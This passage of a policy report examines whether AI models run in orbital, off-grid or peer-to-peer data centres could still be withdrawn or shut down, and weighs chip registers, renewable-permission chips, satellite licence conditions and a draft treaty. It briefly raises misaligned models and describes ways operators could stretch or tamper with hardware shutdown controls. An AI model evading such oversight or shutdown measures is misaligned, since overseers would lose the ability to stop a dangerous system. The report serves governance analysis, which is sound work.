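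Foreign governments are among those investors. *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) cites reports that state-backed funds from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Oman bought shares worth an estimated $15 billion to $17 billion. The paper describes this as more than a fifth of the sale, though it would be 18 to 20 percent of the paper's $85 billion total. These holdings don't come with explicit control over the satellites, but they give several governments a reason to object if Washington ordered a shutdown that cut SpaceX's value.

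It is hard to tell how much of that value depends on Starmind. SpaceX shares rose 1.3 percent to $127.44 on the day of the FCC licence, according to the Los Angeles Times. That added about $22 billion to the value of a company worth roughly $1.7 trillion. But shares often move by that much for no particular reason, and investors may have already expected the licence.

An owner forced to shut down would recover less money from satellites than from a site on land. The owner of a land site can sell its chips, use its turbines elsewhere and stop paying for fuel. A satellite's owner can't bring the chips back, and saves almost nothing by switching them off because sunlight is free. At about $6 million a satellite, a fleet of 100,000 would cost around $600 billion to build and launch. An order to switch off the whole fleet would make that equipment worthless, so SpaceX would have a strong reason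 to fight it in court. An order to delete one model would leave the satellites free to run others, so a government has good reason to target the model if it can.

Orbital computing will also have fewer neighbours who want it removed. Forethought cites an industry tracker's estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of US data centre projects by mid-2025. Satellites have opponents too, including the American Astronomical Society, which asked the FCC to reject Starmind. But the objections the FCC described were mostly about collisions and debris, so the opponents might not care which models the satellites ran.

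The licence terms could add to the pressure. If SpaceX wanted to stop launching for several years because its models had become dangerous, it would have to ask the FCC for more time or risk missing its deadlines and losing its authorisation.

### One company at the controls

Each of 100,000 Starmind satellites could hold a complete copy of a model, and no government could physically collect them. But the number of copies matters less because SpaceX would operate all the satellites and could command them to delete the model. On land, the same number of copies might belong to thousands of owners, some of whom the authorities couldn't identify.

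SpaceX's position is likely to be strongest in the first years. Forethought expects it to be the only company offering cheap heavy-lift launches for several years after Starship becomes fully reusable. It could build orbital data centres during that time, even at a loss, to secure the best orbits and suppliers and keep an advantage long after competitors had similar rockets. Tokos adds that Starlink's main rivals, OneWeb and Amazon Leo, already depend on SpaceX's launches. Anthropic has a partnership with SpaceX and has expressed interest in orbital data centres, and Google has been in talks about them. Several leading AI developers could therefore end up relying on a competitor for their computing in space.

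This concentration has an advantage for the US government, because one order to one company could withdraw a model everywhere in orbit within hours. That would be much easier than finding and visiting thousands of small sites. But it depends on the company's cooperation and the security of its control centre, and if either failed, the government would have no other operator to ask.

SpaceX would also have a conflict of interest, since it runs its own AI laboratory. It might hesitate to withdraw its own model and look for reasons to suspend a rival's. Other governments would have to trust both the company and the US government. Tokos cites researchers who compare dependence on companies like SpaceX to dependence on the chartered trading companies of the 17th century, which used gaps in regulation to dominate vital infrastructure and influence diplomacy. LaRivee and Petit say the US is long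 overdue for a careful review of whether SpaceX could be a "defense-critical monopoly".

Orbit could also help keep AI models withdrawable by making their weights harder to steal. A closed model can be withdrawn only while it stays closed, because a thief who copies the weights can run them anywhere. Forethought expects satellites to be much harder to steal from than buildings, since they have no staff on site and nobody can plug in a storage device. It suggests launching satellites without the weights, sending the weights up over an encrypted link, and making sure they never have to come back down. No data centre on Earth yet meets RAND's highest security level, which would protect weights against the most capable states.

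That advantage is limited as long as developers train their models on the ground. The original weights would still exist in at least one building on Earth, and the control centre that uploads them would also be a target. Running a model in orbit would prevent its theft only if the developer also trained it there, which is much harder.

Orbital computing may not stay concentrated either. Besides Blue Origin's plan for 51,600 satellites, *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* lists an application by Starcloud for up to 88,000 and a planned Chinese constellation of 2,800 by Adaspace. Starcloud and Blue Origin are American companies, so the US government could give them the same orders it could give SpaceX, but it couldn't give those orders to a Chinese operator. If several countries had large constellations, withdrawing a model from orbit would need an agreement among them, as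 it already would on the ground.

### The "no off-switch" problem

A deployment with no operator would be the hardest to undo. Kryś and colleagues worry that decentralised computing could remove "shutdownability", the option of stopping a model's training and inference if people misuse it or if it turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

Kryś and colleagues are concerned about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers coordinate directly with one another. A new machine can join without anyone's approval, and the others use cryptographic proofs to check that it has done its share of the work. If a machine drops out, the network reorganises itself, and any replacement gets the information it needs from its peers. A government would have no company to fine, no central server to seize and no engineer who could send a shutdown command. Kryś and colleagues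 say that people who build decentralised AI recognise this as the "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution. In 2025 developers were still working towards such networks, for inference as well as training.

One reply is that this switch no longer exists for any model with public weights. Anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 can keep it indefinitely, and a court order to Moonshot wouldn't remove any of those copies. Some large models don't need a data centre either. Kryś and colleagues point out that an Apple M3 Ultra computer with 512 GB of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. It makes no difference whether such a copy runs on grid electricity or solar power.

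Kryś and colleagues accept that open weights make shutdown harder, but they argue that publishing a model doesn't by itself spread its abilities widely. Running it for many people takes specialised chips, which are usually in centralised clusters and cost more than most people or groups can afford. Forethought's price estimates support this, at about $256,000 for the computing hardware in one eight-chip server and about $256 million for that in a 10-megawatt site. A government that can't recall a published model could still stop someone from offering it to 30 million people.

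So the reply is right about withdrawing an open-weight model completely, but it doesn't settle whether a government can limit how widely people use one. Off-grid and orbital computing matter to that second question. A 10-megawatt site with its own power could keep serving an open-weight model after the utility had cut off similar sites on the grid. But the authorities could still enter the site or block its network link. In orbit, they would have to go through the operator, which could refuse to host the model in the first place.

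One operator can command every machine in a satellite constellation, which makes it almost the opposite of a peer-to-peer network. Thousands of small servers in many countries, each with a different owner and its own solar panels, would come closest to a system with no off-switch. Matching a 100-megawatt site would take about 8,600 servers with eight H100s each, and the computing hardware alone would cost $2.2 billion. The servers would still need internet connections and replacement chips. Such a network could probably keep an existing model available for a long time, but it would be poor at training a better one.

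How much a government should worry about that depends on what the surviving model can do. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the best models and defences improve in the meantime. Open-weight models currently lag the best models by only months, which leaves little time to prepare defences against a dangerous new ability.

They also point out that decentralised AI could have benefits. Cheap, collectively owned models might protect people and countries from losing economic and political power to a few large providers. Making every deployment easy to switch off therefore has a drawback, because an operator or government that can withdraw a dangerous model can also cut off people who depend on a harmless one. A country that relied on American satellites for its AI might sensibly keep an open-weight model on its own servers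 as a backup, even though no other government could then withdraw it.

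## What rules would keep off-grid and orbital computing under oversight?

Rules that apply to chips and operators would still work after a data centre left the grid, because they don't depend on who supplies the electricity. Governments could start soon with registers of chips, inspections, and legal obligations for companies that rent out computing. For satellites, some rules have to apply before launch, since nobody can add a monitoring device or a cut-off switch afterwards. The most ambitious proposal is a chip that stops working unless an authority keeps renewing its permission. It is years from use and would give that authority a lot of power. None of these rules would do much about a single server running a published model.

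### How ready are the tools?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale of readiness. Physical inspections, export controls and reporting rules are "currently deployable". Chip registries, identity checks by cloud companies and software location checks are "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no basic research. Chips that count their own calculations or switch off without a licence still require research and development. A system in which several governments must all approve a training run before it can start is "speculative". The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari based the ratings on published literature, not new tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

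The last column of the table uses Ansari's ratings where they exist. The other entries are estimates.

| Rule | Who would apply it | What it would catch | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of computing capacity | National governments | Large sites, whatever powers them | Small sites and owners who don't register | Ready |
| Tracking chips from factory to disposal | Chip-making states and sellers | New chips going to remote sites or orbit | Chips sold before tracking began | Near-term |
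| Location reports from chips | Exporting states and chip makers | Chips moved to a forbidden country | What the chips compute | Near-term, in software |
| Renewable permission | Whoever holds the signing key | Operators who ignore an order | Older chips | Needs research |
| Inspection before launch | The licensing state | Undeclared chips and missing security devices | Models uploaded later | Ready, but may need new law |
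| Licence conditions on records and shutdown | The licensing state | Missing records and shutdown commands that fail | An operator that defies its licence | Simple, but may need new law |
| Duties on ground stations | Any state that has them | Service through those stations | Traffic routed through other countries | Ready |
| Duties on cloud sellers | States where the seller does business | Banned customers and uses | Owners who use their own chips | Near-term |
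| Whistleblower protection | National governments | Violations that staff know about | Sites with one owner and no staff | Ready |

### Registering and tracking chips

A compute register would list who owns AI chips, how many they have and where the chips are. The United States briefly had a rule of this kind. According to Ansari, an executive order of October 2023 required cloud companies to report clusters that could do more than 10²⁰ calculations a second (about 100,000 H100s) and had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. A new order revoked it in January 2025.

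A 75-megawatt site with 50,000 H100s would have been below that threshold. A single Starmind satellite, which has the computing power of about 95 H100s, would also be below it, but 100,000 satellites would have the power of about 9.5 million H100s. Rahman found that distributed training can weaken rules based on cluster size, which is another reason for a register to count all the chips an operator controls, wherever they are.

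Tracking would give each chip a serial number and record every sale and move until the chip is destroyed. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips and monitoring known ones should both keep working as sites get smaller, because governments can do both chip by chip. The search for hidden chips fails first. But if tracking works, governments only have to search for chips made before tracking began, and that stock would shrink as old chips failed.

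If monitoring leaves doubts about a site, Koopmanschap and Barten would cut the power to all its chips from a single point. This fallback doesn't carry over to orbit, because nobody can cut a satellite's power without going through its operator. A satellite would need a cut-off inside its own hardware.

### Chips that need permission to keep running

The simplest hardware proposal is for chips to report their location by answering timed signals. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would need several dozen servers around the world and cost less than $1 million over several years. This would help a government notice that someone had moved chips to an isolated site abroad. Versions that also disable a chip in a forbidden country would need an exception for satellites that pass over that country several times a day.

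A renewable permission goes further. In a design by Petrie that Ansari describes, it would work roughly like this:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the authority with a request for a licence.
2. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that contains the random number, so that nobody can reuse an old licence.
3. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key that the manufacturer built permanently into the hardware.
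4. The licence adds to the chip's allowance of computing, and the chip subtracts from the allowance as it works.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops working until it receives a new licence.

Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling something the chip needs, so that defeating one wouldn't be enough. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors.

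The authority would decide how much computing each licence allows. If a licence allowed 30 days at full speed, an operator who defied an order could use at most 30 days' worth of computing, whereas an abandoned satellite might otherwise keep running for five to ten years. However, the operator could stretch the 30 days to 60 by running the chips at half speed. An expiry date would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't change.

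Sending licences to a satellite should be easy. A typical signature is 64 bytes, so even if every security circuit needed its own signature, a satellite with 95 chips would need about 60 megabytes per renewal. A 1-gigabit-per-second laser link could send that in half a second. An isolated site on land could receive its licences through a satellite dish, or someone could carry the signed file there.

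If a satellite lost contact, its AI chips would keep working until the allowance ran out and then stop. They could start again once the satellite was back in contact. The computer that steers the satellite shouldn't need a licence, because a satellite that can't steer might hit another one.

Ansari also describes a RAND design in which an expired licence slows a chip to 1 percent of its normal performance instead of stopping it. That would make a single remote site nearly useless for serving customers. But 100,000 Starmind satellites at 1 percent would still have the computing power of 95,000 H100s, so chips in orbit should stop completely when their licences expire.

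A permission of this kind stops the whole chip, so to withdraw a single model, the authority would have to make renewal depend on a signed report of which weights the chip had loaded. Ansari rates such reports as needing research, partly because existing security features don't cover a model that runs across several chips.

Ansari cites an estimate that counting and enforcement features built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If work began in earnest at the end of 2026, the features would be widespread some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. SpaceX hopes to launch its first Starmind satellites well before then, but each should last only about five years, so their replacements could carry the new chips.

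### What a satellite licence could require

Before launch, inspectors could count a satellite's chips, check their security features and install monitoring devices. If SpaceX launched 100,000 satellites at a steady rate between late 2028 and late 2035, inspectors would have nearly 40 a day to check. They could open only a sample. If 1 percent of the satellites broke the rules, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that did. Inspectors would also have to seal the satellites or stay with them until launch.

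After launch, a government would depend on the operator's records and commands. A licence could require the operator to record which model it sends to each satellite, and to show regularly that it can delete a model from randomly chosen satellites within a set time. These tests should include the backup radio. Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026) reports that the FCC allows SpaceX to send commands by radio only if the laser links fail, so testing the radio might need the agency's permission.

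These conditions would expose a careless operator but wouldn't stop one that deliberately broke them. They also differ from the conditions New Atlas lists for Starmind, which cover orbits, backup radio, debris and deployment dates. The FCC probably can't regulate what a satellite computes, so Congress would have to give that job to the FCC or another agency. This would be easier to do soon, because the FCC is still reviewing other companies' orbital data centres, according to Mathur in *Data centres in space?*, and SpaceX needs another approval before it can use most of the orbits it wants.

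Other countries could attach conditions to the ground stations they license, such as requiring a station's owner to stop carrying a service within hours of an order. The owner couldn't pick out one model from encrypted traffic, so the satellite operator would also have to promise to block that model for users in the country. SpaceX could refuse and route its traffic through a neighbouring country, but it would risk losing its Starlink business in the country that set the conditions.

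Cloud sellers could check who their customers are and how much computing each one uses. Ansari describes a proposal in which sellers add up each customer's chip-hours and report any customer who approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data. A customer could evade this by splitting the work among several sellers, unless the sellers shared their totals. The same duty could apply to a company that rents out computing in orbit.

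A US Commerce Department rule from November 2026 took a first step towards keeping Chinese firms off chip clusters that could train advanced models, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A bill before Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, would also restrict Chinese AI firms' remote use of advanced chips in "overseas datacenters". Whether the bill would cover satellites depends on how the final law defines "overseas datacenters".

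### Several kinds of evidence at once

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, ranging from chip features and sensors to whistleblowers. Because any single check can fail, they intend each layer, if fully developed, to be able to verify an agreement on its own. A state that wanted to cheat would then have to defeat all six. Together the layers would have to show that declared chips are doing what their owner claims and that nobody has a large undeclared stock.

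An off-grid site on land could have all six layers. Inspectors could add some of the devices and sensors to chips already in use there, but on a satellite they would have to add them before launch. The layers that rely on people also work for satellites, because engineers on the ground know which models they have uploaded. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these layers are, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

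US law may soon give some of those people more reason to speak up. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information and forbid employers from punishing them. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says the bill still needed a vote in the House. It covers only export control violations, so an engineer who reported that a company was secretly running a withdrawn model on its satellites would probably get neither the reward nor the protection.

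### Would the draft treaty cover orbit and the sea?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the full text of a possible treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a sixth of the number used to train Kimi K2.5. People could keep using existing models, so the treaty would limit training much more than deployment.

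Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips would count as a group if they are in the same place, have links of more than 25 gigabits a second between them, or work together on a task. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of these groups and would then update it at least every 90 days. It could move chips only after giving 14 days' notice and getting approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the treaty's technical body had certified its destruction.

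Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level of training, which is one reason for the threshold. Their combined memory is also slightly too small to hold Kimi K3, even at half a byte per parameter. But an unregistered owner could still run a trillion-parameter model, so the treaty would leave many useful models unmonitored.

An off-grid site would be subject to the same rules as any other. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every declared site from an international airport within 12 hours, and it forbids countries from spreading chips over more places than inspectors can monitor.

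The draft treaty's duties apply to chips within each country's jurisdiction. The United States has jurisdiction over the satellites it registers, so the treaty would seem to cover Starmind. A single satellite exceeds the threshold, and with laser links faster than 25 gigabits a second the whole constellation would count as one group.

But the draft requires continuous on-site verification, which nobody can provide in orbit. It also requires countries to switch off any chips whose use they can't verify well enough. Read strictly, these requirements would ban orbital data centres until features inside the chips were good enough to replace inspectors. The technical body could approve such features, so the ban wouldn't have to be permanent.

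At sea, the treaty would seem to cover a ship flying a member's flag, but not one registered in a nonmember country. A float in the middle of the Pacific would also be hard to reach within 12 hours. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, so a flag of convenience would help only an owner who already had chips or could smuggle them. Negotiators could avoid much of the doubt about coverage by naming satellites and vessels in the treaty.

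### Costs, tampering and the danger of a central switch

The hardware looks cheap, but employing inspectors looks expensive. The draft treaty cites US nuclear power plants, each of which has two resident government inspectors, as a precedent. The world had at least 10,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts in 2023, so placing two inspectors at each would take at least 20,000 people. Inspecting large sites in person and smaller ones remotely would cost much less, but remote checks depend on chips that owners can't easily tamper with.

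Ansari thinks the risk of tampering depends on who attempts it. A company would mostly look for software flaws, which existing security methods can address. A well-funded criminal group might interfere with a chip's power supply to confuse its licence check, and Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per security circuit leaves enough room to defend against this. A state could alter chips in a laboratory, but only one at a time, so it would do better to plant a flaw during design or manufacturing. Ansari wants tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as with nuclear safeguards. Chips in orbit would be out of reach of both physical tampering and inspection.

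The most serious objection is that whoever controls the central switch could shut down another country's AI in a trade dispute, or a political opponent's AI. Ansari rates remote shutdown as politically speculative because few countries would buy chips that Washington could turn off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

If three governments share control of a licence and any one of them can renew it, all three have to refuse before a dangerous system stops. If all three have to sign, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. Requiring two of the three to sign is a reasonable compromise, but two allies could still use it against the third.

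A permission system would also make computing less resilient. An earthquake, a cut cable or an attack on the authority's servers could stop chips that hospitals needed. Longer licences reduce this danger, but they also give an operator who defies the authority the same extra time to keep running. A thirty-day licence might be reasonable for a commercial satellite, while a remote clinic might need a year. Armed forces would probably refuse to let a foreign authority shut off their chips, and exempting them would leave some of the users most interested in computing that survives an attack outside the system.

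Finally, some states would stay outside the rules, and a state with its own chips and rockets could ignore them entirely. For now, states that stay out would struggle to get advanced chips without the cooperation of a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. Ansari warns that this control over supply may not last, because China is building its own chip industry and the best hardware controls might take most of a decade to arrive.

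### What the United States and China are doing

The United States is close to requiring one of these tools. By December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports that one of them, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The act would also require chip makers to share credible information about smuggling, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

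The chip industry's main objection has weakened. In March its trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia then announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips for government audits.

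The Chip Security Act would leave large gaps in overseeing dispersed computing. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version a House committee passed in March, which covers chips exported to a foreign country or moved within one. The bill would therefore not cover an off-grid site in Texas, and probably not Starmind either, since US rules don't treat a launch into space as an export. The Commerce Department would have a year to act and could choose periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that owners could hide chips before an audit they knew was coming.

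All three bills aim to keep chips and chip-making equipment away from China. They don't limit what American companies do with their own chips, and the FCC's chairman praised Starmind as a way to keep America's lead in "super intelligence". Still, a later government could extend a system for tracking exported chips to cover chips at home and in orbit.

The United States and China would have to lead Scher and colleagues' treaty. In September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help if a model on one country's satellites began attacking computers in the other. Counting each other's chips before launch would require a separate agreement on inspections.
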